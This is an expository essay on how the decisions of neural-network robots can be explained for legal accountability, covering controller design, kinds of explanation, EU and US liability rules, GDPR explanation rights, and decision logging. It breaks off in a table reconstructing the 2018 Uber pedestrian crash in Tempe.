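# Explaining the Decisions of Neural-Network Robots for Legal Accountability

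## What has to be translated, and who needs the translation?

Neural networks control many robots, including cars, delivery carts, factory arms and humanoids. A neural network is a long calculation whose numbers come from training on examples, and no engineer writes its rules. When such a robot hurts someone, investigators, courts and the injured person want to know why it moved as it did, and the most direct answer is a very large amount of arithmetic. Explaining the decision means turning that arithmetic into statements that people without technical training can understand and experts can check.

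Some robots need hardly any translation. The belief-desire-intention robot, an older design, stores its goals and its "beliefs" about the world as written symbols. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a robot keeps a log of these entries, from which a program later picks the ones that led to an action. The resulting explanation has the same form as the ones people give for each other's actions, such as "the boy opened the window because he believed someone was outside." Engineers had good reason to move on from this design, though. According to Weber and Wermter (2020), in *Integrating Intrinsic and Extrinsic Explainability*, a position paper on humanoid robots, symbolic planners are explainable but cope badly with perception and with learning in complex surroundings. Neural networks handle both, but they leave no readable list of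 beliefs.

### What a neural controller computes

A neural controller is a network of neurons, artificial or living, that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Roboticists use the word "policy" for the mapping from what a robot senses to what it does. A policy can be written as rules or, as in a neural controller, learned.

A small and early example makes the steps easy to follow. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, built a network at the chip maker NVIDIA that steered a car from a single front camera. Each image reaches the network as a grid of numbers. An artificial neuron takes some of those numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function f, which often just replaces negative results with zero:

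output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

If a neuron has inputs of 0.8 and 0.2, weights of 1.5 and −2 and a constant of zero, the weighted sum is 0.8, and the neuron passes that on. Many such neurons side by side make a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. NVIDIA's network had nine layers. The system ran at 30 frames per second, and its whole decision each time was one number, the inverse of the turning radius, which was negative for a left turn, positive for a right turn and zero for straight ahead.

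The NVIDIA team collected about 72 hours of human driving and selected stretches in which the driver kept to a lane. A procedure called back-propagation then repeatedly made small adjustments to the network's weights to reduce the difference between its proposed steering and the driver's. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the trained network steered about 98 percent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The engineers had supplied the examples and the measure of error, but they had not chosen the weights or written anything about kerbs or lane markings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, makes the same point about neural networks in general: people specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

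It is hard to attribute the car's turn to particular numbers in the network, because each number is used in many places. Even this network, tiny by current standards, had about 250,000 adjustable numbers, or weights, and 27 million connections, so each weight was used in more than a hundred connections on average. Several of the layers slide the same small filter across the whole picture, so a weight that helps to pick out the road edge at the bottom left also operates on the sky, and changing it alters the response everywhere.

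Looking at single neurons is not much more helpful. Many respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a common hypothesis that a network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons and therefore overlaps them. Brains seem to do something similar. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) recounts that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which responded to pictures of the actress, also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. Still, neurons that stand for one concept can sit in the same layer as neurons that mix many. And when Bojarski and colleagues displayed the activity of their network's early layers on an unpaved road, the outline of the road was plainly visible, although they had never trained the network to find it. But we cannot tell from the outline how much it contributed to the steering, and the team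 reported no clear boundary between the parts of the network that found features and the parts that steered.

Living neurons can also control a robot. Experimenters grow them on a chip with electrodes, deliver sensor signals as electrical pulses and convert the cells' firing into movement commands. The connections between cells then function like the weights in an artificial network but are not listed in any file.

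### Modules, single networks and robots that take instructions

Suppose a delivery robot is travelling along a pavement at dusk, and a man is kneeling beside a row of rubbish bins to tie his shoe. The robot passes the bins without slowing down, leaving the narrow gap it usually leaves for them, and breaks the man's wrist.

How far an investigator gets with this depends first on how the robot's makers divided up its processing. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the modular design that dominated self-driving cars for more than two decades. A perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module converts the path into steering and braking. People defined the data that pass between these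 modules, so in a modular delivery robot the investigator could inspect what perception sent to planning and find an entry such as "bin, stationary, 0.4 metres to the right". In that case, the error began in perception, and the planner acted correctly for a bin.

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) cites this traceability as one advantage of modular systems. However, these systems also lose information, because an object detector typically passes the planner only a box and a label, without any other context from the scene. Perception modules also commonly contain neural networks of their own, so the entry shows where the mistake arose but not why the detector classed a kneeling man as a bin.

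An end-to-end controller, such as NVIDIA's 2016 network, is a single learned network that turns sensor data into movement without separately built perception and planning parts. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's driving software switched to this design in 2024, when version 12 replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network. Such a system may have no entry reading "bin" to find. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the loss of interpretability as one of the design's significant drawbacks, which affects debugging, verification and safety guarantees.

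*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that "end-to-end" has become an overloaded term. Many systems described this way keep recognisable parts and train them together around the final driving behaviour. An investigator therefore learns little from the term, and it is more useful to find out which intermediate outputs the particular robot produces and whether its movements depended on them.

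Newer controllers also take instructions in words. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural controller that takes images and text as input and outputs movements, sometimes with written reasoning. Engineers usually take a model already trained on web images and text and train it further on robot data. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of a sequence of actions Aₜ given an observation oₜ, which is made up of camera images, the instruction and the state of the robot's own body. Most of the recent models in their survey have 3 to 7 billion parameters, at least 12,000 times as many as the NVIDIA network.

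According to the same survey, most VLAs use only current input, so a person who was in view two seconds ago but is now hidden behind a van has no influence on the output. The survey also found that VLAs that handle objects now usually compute a batch of movements at once, so the movement at the moment of impact may be based on an earlier image. Most VLAs for navigation still compute one step at a time.

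Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2026, is a current example. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that it can control an entire humanoid. When told to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf, the robot walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it to the bin and places it inside. These are the company's own claims, and the announcement does not give the model's size or internal structure. A separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the longer tasks and talks to people, while the VLA moves the limbs. Anyone who asks such a robot why it did something may therefore get the answer from a model that did not compute the movement.

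### Four things called explanation

People use the word "explanation" for several different things, and a manufacturer can supply one of them to someone who needed another.

The most basic form of disclosure is access to the code and weights. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) counts this as transparency, which includes handing over raw information whether or not anyone can understand it. Explanation, as the paper defines it, begins when someone puts that information into an understandable form. French law on algorithms used by government shows how easily the two can overlap. Among other things, it requires disclosure of the parameters and their weights in the individual case. For a benefits formula with ten terms, that amounts to an explanation. For the delivery robot, it would be a hard disk full of decimals, which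 the man with the broken wrist could not use, although an expert could run the network and test it.

A general account describes how the system behaves as a whole, including what it does, what data its makers trained it on, which weaknesses they know of and where nobody should use it. Beaudouin and colleagues call this a global explanation and compare it to a user's manual. They call an account of one decision a local explanation. It can be a decision log (the stored record of what the robot sensed, computed and did), a map of the image regions that counted most, or a tool for trying out "what if" variations.

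A general description of the robot's behaviour cannot replace an explanation of a single decision, or vice versa. A manual may state correctly that the robot stops for pedestrians in nearly all tests without explaining the collision by the bins. Weber and Wermter warn that an agent's explanation of one decision does not guarantee that it will decide similarly in a similar situation. A single accident report is therefore not enough to conclude that the robot fails whenever people kneel.

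A justification, by contrast, measures the decision against a standard. Robotics writing often blurs this distinction. Sado and colleagues, for example, speak of robots that "justify" their behaviour to a lay user when they mean that the robots make it understandable. Suppose the robot kept going because its controller responded to the kneeling man exactly as it responds to bins. That would be a complete causal account, but it would excuse nobody. Whether the conduct was acceptable depends on traffic rules, the care that the law expects and what the makers promised, none of which anyone can determine from the network's weights.

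### Faithful and plausible

Any of these accounts can be false and still sound convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A faithful explanation of the accident identifies what produced the movement. A merely plausible one might be "the path ahead appeared clear", which fits the facts but could have come from someone who had never examined the controller.

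Plausible explanations are easy to produce. Developers can train a separate program on explanations that people have written, and it will produce more in the same style, but these may not match how the decision-making program works. The 2020 paper describes this arrangement and gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. It suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since it can affect the legal outcome. A similar problem can arise with robots. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of reasoning in self-driving systems, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of text that looks like reasoning although a separate planner produced the action.

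A faithful report can also be wrong about the world. Tang and colleagues note that a plausible chain of reasoning can misstate a pedestrian's position. If the controller acted on that wrong position, a report that includes it is faithful and would be useful to an investigator.

Checking faithfulness is harder than defining it. Researchers can inspect a model's weights but not its reasoning in human terms, so they rely on indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats this as an open problem.

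### Who asks what about the man by the bins

The engineer wants to stop it happening again, and so needs to know whether the robot would have braked if the man had been standing, if the bins had not been there, or if it had been noon. The engineer also needs to know whether the training data contained any kneeling people. Answering these questions about a single decision requires access to the network. An engineer can accept a rough explanation, because a fix based on a wrong one will probably fail its next test.

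The insurer cares less about the single wrist case than about the fleet. Unlike a dirty lens, which affects only one robot, a flaw in the weights is present in every robot that runs the same software. The insurer therefore asks how often this kind of failure will recur and which other company should share the cost.

The regulator has to decide whether the robots may go out tomorrow, and needs a general account that has held up in testing. Headline success rates are of limited help because they don't distinguish between kinds of failure. Kadam and Parsa cite a navigation VLA that reached its goal among pedestrians without collision in 85 percent of trials. A regulator would want to know how many of the remaining trials ended with the robot stuck and how many with it hitting someone.

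The court examines a single past event that nobody can repeat, and decides between parties who each have a reason to prefer a certain account of it. The facts it needs depend on the liability rule that applies. Under any rule, if the court relies on an explanation of the robot's decision, that explanation must be faithful to how the robot made the decision, and the party it hurts must be able to challenge it.

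The victim's questions are the plainest and in some ways the hardest to answer. Beaudouin and colleagues hold that the level of detail should depend on the audience's expertise and time, and an injured man has little knowledge of neural networks and little time to learn about them. Weber and Wermter observe that a highlighted pixel means very little to a human reader, so a heatmap of important pixels will not help him. He wants to know whether the machine was in the wrong, which calls for a justification, and who is responsible. He will also ask whether it saw him. The camera recorded him, but the calculation may have contained nothing that distinguished him from the bins.

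## What must be known about a robot's decision to decide who is liable?

On some legal routes open to the man with the broken wrist, a court can award him compensation without learning why the robot kept going. It only has to decide whether the robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect. On other routes, it has to decide what the makers could have foreseen, whether a particular failing of theirs caused the injury, or what somebody intended. The workings of the neural controller may then become relevant.

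### When courts require an explanation

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) examines when US law requires people to explain their decisions, and recommends that AI systems meet a similar standard for now. According to the paper, a demand for an explanation is reasonable if the decision affected someone other than the decision-maker, if knowing about a mistake would be useful, and if there is some reason to suspect one. A self-driving car suddenly leaving an empty road is enough reason to suspect a mistake, and so, presumably, is a robot running into a man who is not moving.

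Even then, the law does not always require an explanation. Juries never have to explain why they believed a witness. Strict liability makes explanations irrelevant because it does not depend on proof of fault. A manufacturer that is strictly liable for a badly designed product must pay regardless of why it chose the design.

Where the law does require an explanation, the standard that Doshi-Velez and colleagues derive from it is fairly modest. An observer must be able to tell how far a particular input influenced the outcome. Courts do not trace signals through the neurons of a human witness, and they would not need to trace numbers through a network either. In the paper's notation, the AI system takes an input x and produces an output ŷ. The explanation is a simpler rule that people can read, and its output ỹ has to satisfy

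ỹ ≈ ŷ for x and for inputs close to x

If a bank says it refused a loan because of low income, and the income figure turns out to be a clerical error, correcting it should change the decision. An expert can check this by running the system again with the corrected figure. This is a counterfactual query, a question about what the system would have done had the situation differed in a stated way. It requires a working copy of the system but no knowledge of its internals.

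Testing whether a particular factor changed a decision is easier for loans than for robots. A loan application has a box for income, but no single number in a camera image represents "kneeling". To find out whether the robot would have stopped for a standing man, an expert has to produce images in which he stands and everything else stays the same, and the other side can dispute details such as the shadows. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider explanation most straightforward when the relevant factors are known in advance, because engineers can then train the system to report them, but they note that in litigation the factors usually emerge only afterwards. If the information is missing, they fall back on courts' existing power to draw conclusions against a party that could have supplied it.

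### Defective products

A robot's inner workings matter least in product liability claims. Injured people brought these claims against robot makers long before robots ran on large neural networks. *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026), a Legal 500 guide for manufacturers, mentions a Michigan jury that awarded $10 million in the early 1980s after a robotic system killed a worker in a car factory.

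US product liability is mostly state law, and the details vary, but claimants can generally allege a manufacturing defect, a failure to warn or a design defect. A manufacturing defect means that one unit departed from its intended design, for example because of a miswired sensor. Robots running the same software version should have identical network weights, so an engineer can check for an equivalent defect in the network by comparing the files. For a failure to warn, the claimant must show that the manufacturer knew or should have known of a risk and did not communicate it adequately, but does not have to prove that the engineering was flawed. If the company's own tests had shown the robot passing too close to people on the ground, the test reports would be the main evidence.

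A design defect is harder to assess, since the robot worked as designed. Some courts ask whether it performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. A robot that breaks the wrist of a man tying his shoe probably fails that test. Other courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits and compare the design with a feasible, safer alternative. According to The Legal 500, neither test fits autonomous systems neatly, and claimants can argue that a different sensor, motion planner or speed limit would have prevented the accident.

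How much must be known about the network depends on the alternative design the claimant proposes. A bumper that cuts the motor on contact would have limited the injury whatever the network had computed. If the proposed alternative is the same network trained on more images of kneeling people, someone has to show that this other network would have stopped. The most direct way to show this would be to train that network and run it on the recorded scene. This is expensive, and the parties could still dispute the result because two training runs on the same data can produce different networks.

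A delivery company might argue that it sells a service, which courts have traditionally judged under negligence rules. That defence is weakening in the United States, where courts have become more willing to apply product liability to software and AI-driven systems supplied as a service.

### The new European rules on defects

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will help claimants who cannot explain the product that hurt them. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. If the robot by the bins has been in use since 2025,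 the older rules apply to it. A later claimant will rely on the exact wording of the national statute.

As Chambers' *Defective by Design* stresses, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. This test concerns the robot's behaviour, and a claimant can meet it with evidence from outside the robot, such as trials with a kneeling dummy.

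If he lacks such evidence, he can ask the court under Article 9 to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. He must first present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product is defective.

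Article 10 also requires the same presumption if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of such a defect.

Another presumption in the same article applies if the claimant, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. If he shows that the defect, the link or both are likely, the court must presume them. According to the directive's recitals, someone suing over an AI system need not explain the system's characteristics, or how they make proof harder, to establish that the difficulties are excessive. For the man by the bins, a series of trials in which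 the same model of robot repeatedly struck a kneeling dummy might be enough to show the required likelihood.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and an explanation of the network can help it do so. If the company can show that the robot recognised a person and braked, but slipped on spilled oil, it may escape liability. If it cannot explain the movement, the presumption stands. Critics could object that this only moves the burden from one party to another. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, makes this objection about securities fraud, where a party who has to disprove reliance on a misstatement faces the same opaque system. But a robot's manufacturer is in a much better position than a pedestrian because it has the weights, the training data and the engineers, and it chose the design.

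Under Article 11, a manufacturer is generally not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone could have explained it, so a company that argues only that nobody can read a defect out of billions of weights does not meet it. A test with a kneeling person would have revealed the behaviour even if its cause inside the network remained unknown.

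Robots that change after sale also raise the question of who is responsible for a defect. According to the European Parliament, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as its manufacturer. A delivery company that retrains the robot on its own recordings could fall under this rule. According to an article on Swiss law published by Mondaq, liability similarly depends on the source of the defect, which might be the maker's failure to safeguard the learning process or the operator's use of unsuitable training data. Comparing the network before and after retraining would help to identify that source and therefore who is liable.

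Bathaee opposes strict liability for AI. He argues that strict liability works by encouraging precautions, and that people cannot take precautions against effects they cannot predict, so it would mainly frighten small firms out of the market. He underestimates what a firm can do about a risk it does not understand. It can lower the robot's speed, test it in more situations, or buy insurance, for which an accident rate is more useful than an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues write that strict product liability is traditionally justified because manufacturers have the resources and expertise to inspect and test their products, while consumers presumably do not. That seems at least as true of neural controllers as of simpler products.

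In the United Kingdom, compensation for accidents caused by self-driving cars largely doesn't depend on an inquiry into the car's decision. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays people injured in an accident that the vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation scheme, under which a company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the vehicle drives itself. The safety principles under the Act must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard concerns conduct on the road, so a company can meet or miss it even if no one can interpret its network. The Act also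 makes it an offence for the company to give false safety information or withhold safety information from the authorities. The United States has no comparable national statute on who is liable for a self-driving car.

### Negligence and causation

To succeed in negligence, a claimant must show that a designer, manufacturer or operator owed him reasonable care, fell short of it and thereby caused foreseeable harm. In Europe, the proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped him with this too. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* records that it was to set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over damage by AI systems. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so these claims remain subject to national rules.

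Bathaee mainly argues that the foreseeability test fails for opaque systems. Under this test, courts limit liability to consequences that a reasonable person could have foreseen. If even the creator of an AI system cannot tell what it will do, he reasons, a reasonable person cannot either, and the test becomes an arbitrary cut-off. Huberman similarly warns that harm from learning machines may not be traceable to any wrongful act by a designer, manufacturer or user.

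The argument is weaker than it seems for a robot on a pavement. Liability for negligence generally depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, and Bathaee himself cites a textbook to this effect. Even if nobody predicted that this network would treat this man as a bin, everyone involved knew that a delivery robot might hit a pedestrian. Bathaee's examples come mainly from finance, where a trading program could manipulate the market in a way its makers had never considered, whereas the ways a heavy object can injure someone on a pavement are familiar to most people.

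Foreseeability is harder to judge when the robot learns from its owner or a third person intervenes. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* gives the example of a man who knocks a delivery drone out of the sky with a baseball, so that it falls on a child. A court could judge whether the drone's maker should have foreseen this without examining the drone's controller. In another of the article's examples, a racist customer installs purchased software in a robot butler and teaches it his attitudes before a Black delivery driver comes to the door. In that case, a court might want to know how easily the robot could pick up such behaviour and whether the seller could have limited it.

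Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, goes further and argues that describing AI as autonomous and unexplainable misleads lawyers about whether existing rules are adequate. For Kim, the main challenge is that many people's conduct contributes to the harm. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, lists the points at which people make choices, including data selection, training, testing and tuning. These choices suggest different questions about the robot by the bins. Did anyone include people kneeling or sitting on the ground in the training data? Did anyone test for them? Did the operator reduce the speed after earlier near misses? The answers are in test plans, emails and engineers' testimony, and a court can find the company careless without knowing what the network's weights represent.

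The network's decision may matter again when the court considers causation. Even if the company carelessly omitted kneeling people from its training data, it can argue that the robot would have hit the man anyway, perhaps because glare from the low sun hid him from the camera. The court then has to decide what would have happened without the omission. A counterfactual query to the existing network can help. If the robot stops when the images are changed only to show the man standing, the glare was probably not to blame. This result would not prove that better data would have saved him, but courts decide civil cases on likelihood, and the result might suffice when combined with what is known about training such networks.

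Bathaee would reply that such questions cannot be answered for some systems. He distinguishes weak black boxes, which experts can probe to roughly rank the factors that matter, from strong ones, which are entirely opaque even to reverse engineering, though he admits that these are idealisations. If someone has kept the exact version of a robot's neural controller that was running, it is hardly ever a strong black box, because an expert can always change its inputs and observe the outputs. Bathaee makes the same point about an investment fund that has to prove why its AI bought a share. Without a snapshot of the system, the fund has nothing for an expert to experiment on. Even when experts can produce a ranking, it can mislead a court deciding a single case, because a factor that ranks low overall can be decisive in that case.

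In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, Chesterman distinguishes three kinds of opacity. A court order can remove opacity that comes from secrecy, and courts can call experts when it comes from complexity. Only systems that are opaque by nature may need new forms of explanation, or an acceptance that some decisions cannot be explained. Much of the opacity a claimant first encounters is probably secrecy, because the manufacturer has the network's weights and the claimant does not.

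Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. If an AI system merely assists a person, the person's intent and foresight should count most. If it acts autonomously, the claimant's burden of proof should be lighter, and liability should depend on how transparent the system is, what constraints its creators or users placed on it, and how closely they monitored it. For the delivery robot, this would require much the same evidence about human choices that Kim and Tschider emphasise.

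### Intent, recklessness and the programmer's mind

Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness. Intent means, roughly, that a person aimed at a result or knew it was practically certain to follow. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Bathaee states that machines have no intent, and prosecutors would have to look for it in people. If someone ordered the robot to drive into the man, the stored instruction would be better evidence of intent than the network's weights. If managers had read reports of collisions with crouching people and kept the fleet running, that could be reckless even if no engineer had found the cause.

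The law is less clear when a legal rule depends on someone's state of mind but a program took a step that no person considered at the time. The best-known ruling on this is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract case. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, an oversight after a password change cut off its own trading program from outside market prices. The exchange then automatically closed the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, by placing orders to buy ether at the best available price. Almost the only sell orders came from the trading software of another firm, B2C2, which had fallen back on a default price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. In 13 trades, the customers were charged about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

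Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because B2C2 had known of the customers' mistake. No human at B2C2 had been aware of the trades as they happened, so the majority looked to the programmer, a director named Maxime Boonen. It asked whether he had written the software knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept such an offer, and whether he had meant to exploit this. Boonen explained that the software needed some price to work with even when the exchange showed no usable orders. The court found that he did not have the required knowledge, and B2C2 won on the contract claim.

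The majority relied on the fact that B2C2's algorithm was deterministic, meaning both that the same input always produced the same output and that the software did just what its programmer had programmed it to do. A neural controller can meet the first condition without meeting the second. If its weights are fixed and it does not draw its movements at random from a probability distribution, it will respond identically to identical images, but no programmer chose its response to a kneeling man next to bins. The court could ask Boonen why he had picked the number 10, whereas an engineer asked why the robot passed so close could only describe the training data and the measure of error.

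The lawyers Whitaker and Varney conclude that the programmer's knowledge may be of limited help with machine learning, since programmers cannot fully know at the outset how the system will behave. There is also usually more than one programmer, and the law firm Kingsley Napley points out that the inquiry becomes far harder with a team, or when it is unclear which part of the software caused the problem.

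Parts of the ruling would still apply well to robots. The Singapore Court of Appeal asked whether programmers had contemplated a type of mistake, and did not require them to have foreseen the particular one. It also extended the relevant period from the time of programming to the moment of contract, so someone who discovers a problem later and lets the program run in order to profit cannot plead earlier ignorance. In a robot case, the court would ask what the company had learned about a type of accident by the time of the collision, which it could determine without an explanation of the network.

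Lord Mance, who dissented, would have decided the case without examining the programmer's state of mind. As Whitaker and Varney summarise his view, the question was whether a reasonable and honest trader would have seen that such abnormal prices could only result from a fundamental error. A court could similarly compare a robot's behaviour with that of a careful person in the same situation. That is workable for negligence but would be a drastic step in criminal law, where courts could convict people of intending something they had never thought about.

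### Does a right to explanation cover a movement?

Besides suing, the man could try to demand an explanation directly. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Legal requirements on explainability in machine learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020) lists the conditions for this right. The decision must involve personal data, rest solely on automated processing, and have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2020, scholars still disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation, because the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in a non-binding recital.

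The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the dispute on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. It could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome, which is in effect a counterfactual query. If the company claimed trade secrets, it had to submit the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the interests on both sides.

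An explanation could help an injured pedestrian by showing whether the robot would have stopped had he been standing, but it is doubtful that he has a right to one. Brkan and Bonnet (2020), in *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR’s Quest for Explanation*, imagine a self-driving car that misjudges its braking distance on an icy road and severely injures a passenger. The car used only data about weather, road, tyre grip and the distance to other vehicles. None of this is personal data, so the GDPR gives the passenger no right to an explanation. Brkan and Bonnet regard this as a gap and argue for a right that would apply whatever type of data the system used.

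The man by the bins has a somewhat better case, because the camera recorded him, and an image of an identifiable person is personal data. He would still have to argue that the robot's movement was a "decision" based on those data. In an earlier credit case, C-634/21, the Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score, so a movement is not obviously excluded. But at 30 frames per second, the rate of NVIDIA's 2016 car, a robot would produce 300 separate outputs during a ten-second approach to the bins, and none of them much resembles the refusal of a contract. Both rulings concerned credit scoring, and a court would have to extend them considerably to cover a collision.

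The EU's AI Act is even less help to him. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions and to make the systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output, but it gives nothing directly to the people a system injures. Article 86 does give affected people a right to clear and meaningful explanations, but only when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in one of the fields listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit or policing. Pavement delivery is not one of these fields, and the robot moves without anyone at the company making a decision based on its output.

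The Legal 500 reports that amendments in 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed certain obligations that were due to start in August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems in the Annex III fields, including Article 13, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation start on 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is unclear how much use anyone can make of it before December 2027.

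The man's best chance of an explanation in the EU is therefore the Product Liability Directive, although it does not grant a right to one. Under Article 9, a court that orders a manufacturer to disclose evidence can also require it to present that evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This applies whether or not the robot processed personal data or made a movement that counts as a decision. The man must first bring a plausible claim, and the manufacturer only has to disclose evidence at its disposal.

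## What record of the decision survives an accident?

A court can order a manufacturer to disclose only evidence that still exists. For the robot by the bins, the surviving evidence depends on what the robot stored in the seconds before the collision and what the company kept afterwards. Camera footage would show that the kneeling man was in view. To learn why the robot kept going, an expert needs either a readable record of what its software computed or enough data to run the computation again.

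### What a replay requires

In a replay, an expert gives the same controller the same input and checks that it produces the same movement. One step of a neural controller has the form

(aₜ, hₜ) = F(θ, oₜ, hₜ₋₁, ξₜ)

The software F takes the network's weights θ, the sensor data oₜ, any internal state hₜ₋₁ carried over from the previous step, and any random numbers ξₜ the controller uses. It computes a movement aₜ and an updated internal state hₜ. An expert who is missing any one of these inputs can only approximate the decision.

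Sensor data take up the most space. A single full-HD colour camera running at 30 frames per second produces about 187 megabytes of raw data per second, or 670 gigabytes per hour, and many robots have several cameras. Compressing the video saves space but changes the pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, so the network would receive different numbers in a replay than it did originally. One solution is to keep only the last half-minute or so of raw data and save them permanently when something goes wrong.

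The weights can be large too, but the company needs only one archive copy of each version. The robot just has to record which version it was running, ideally by logging a hash of the weights file, a short string that changes if any weight does. Without an archive, the next software update may destroy the only copy. A controller made of living neurons can't be archived this way, because its cells change and die.

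The internal state matters for controllers that follow objects over time. If a robot had tracked the man for four seconds, a replay that began with the last image would leave out that history. Most current VLAs use only the latest input, so they have little internal state to store. Some controllers choose their movements at random from a probability distribution. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so an expert who has the seed can reproduce the choice.

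To check the replay, the expert also needs the movement commands that the robot sent and time stamps that link each command to an image. Even then, the replay may not match exactly. Computers round decimals, so in standard computer arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Graphics chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so their results can vary in the same way. The difference rarely matters, but it can change a very close decision. The expert can therefore run the replay many times and report how often the robot stops.

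The event data recorder in most modern cars stores speed, throttle, braking and seat-belt use for a few seconds around a crash. It can show that a car did not brake, but it holds no camera images, weights or internal state. A sudden change in speed usually triggers the recorder, so it may miss a collision with a person, whose body barely slows a car. Similarly, a robot might break someone's wrist without registering an impact.

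### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates such accidents in the United States. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber supplied data from the whole trip and played back the sensor information for investigators, who used it to reconstruct how the system had labelled Herzberg and where it had predicted she would go. The first label came from radar and the later ones from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

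| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
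| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

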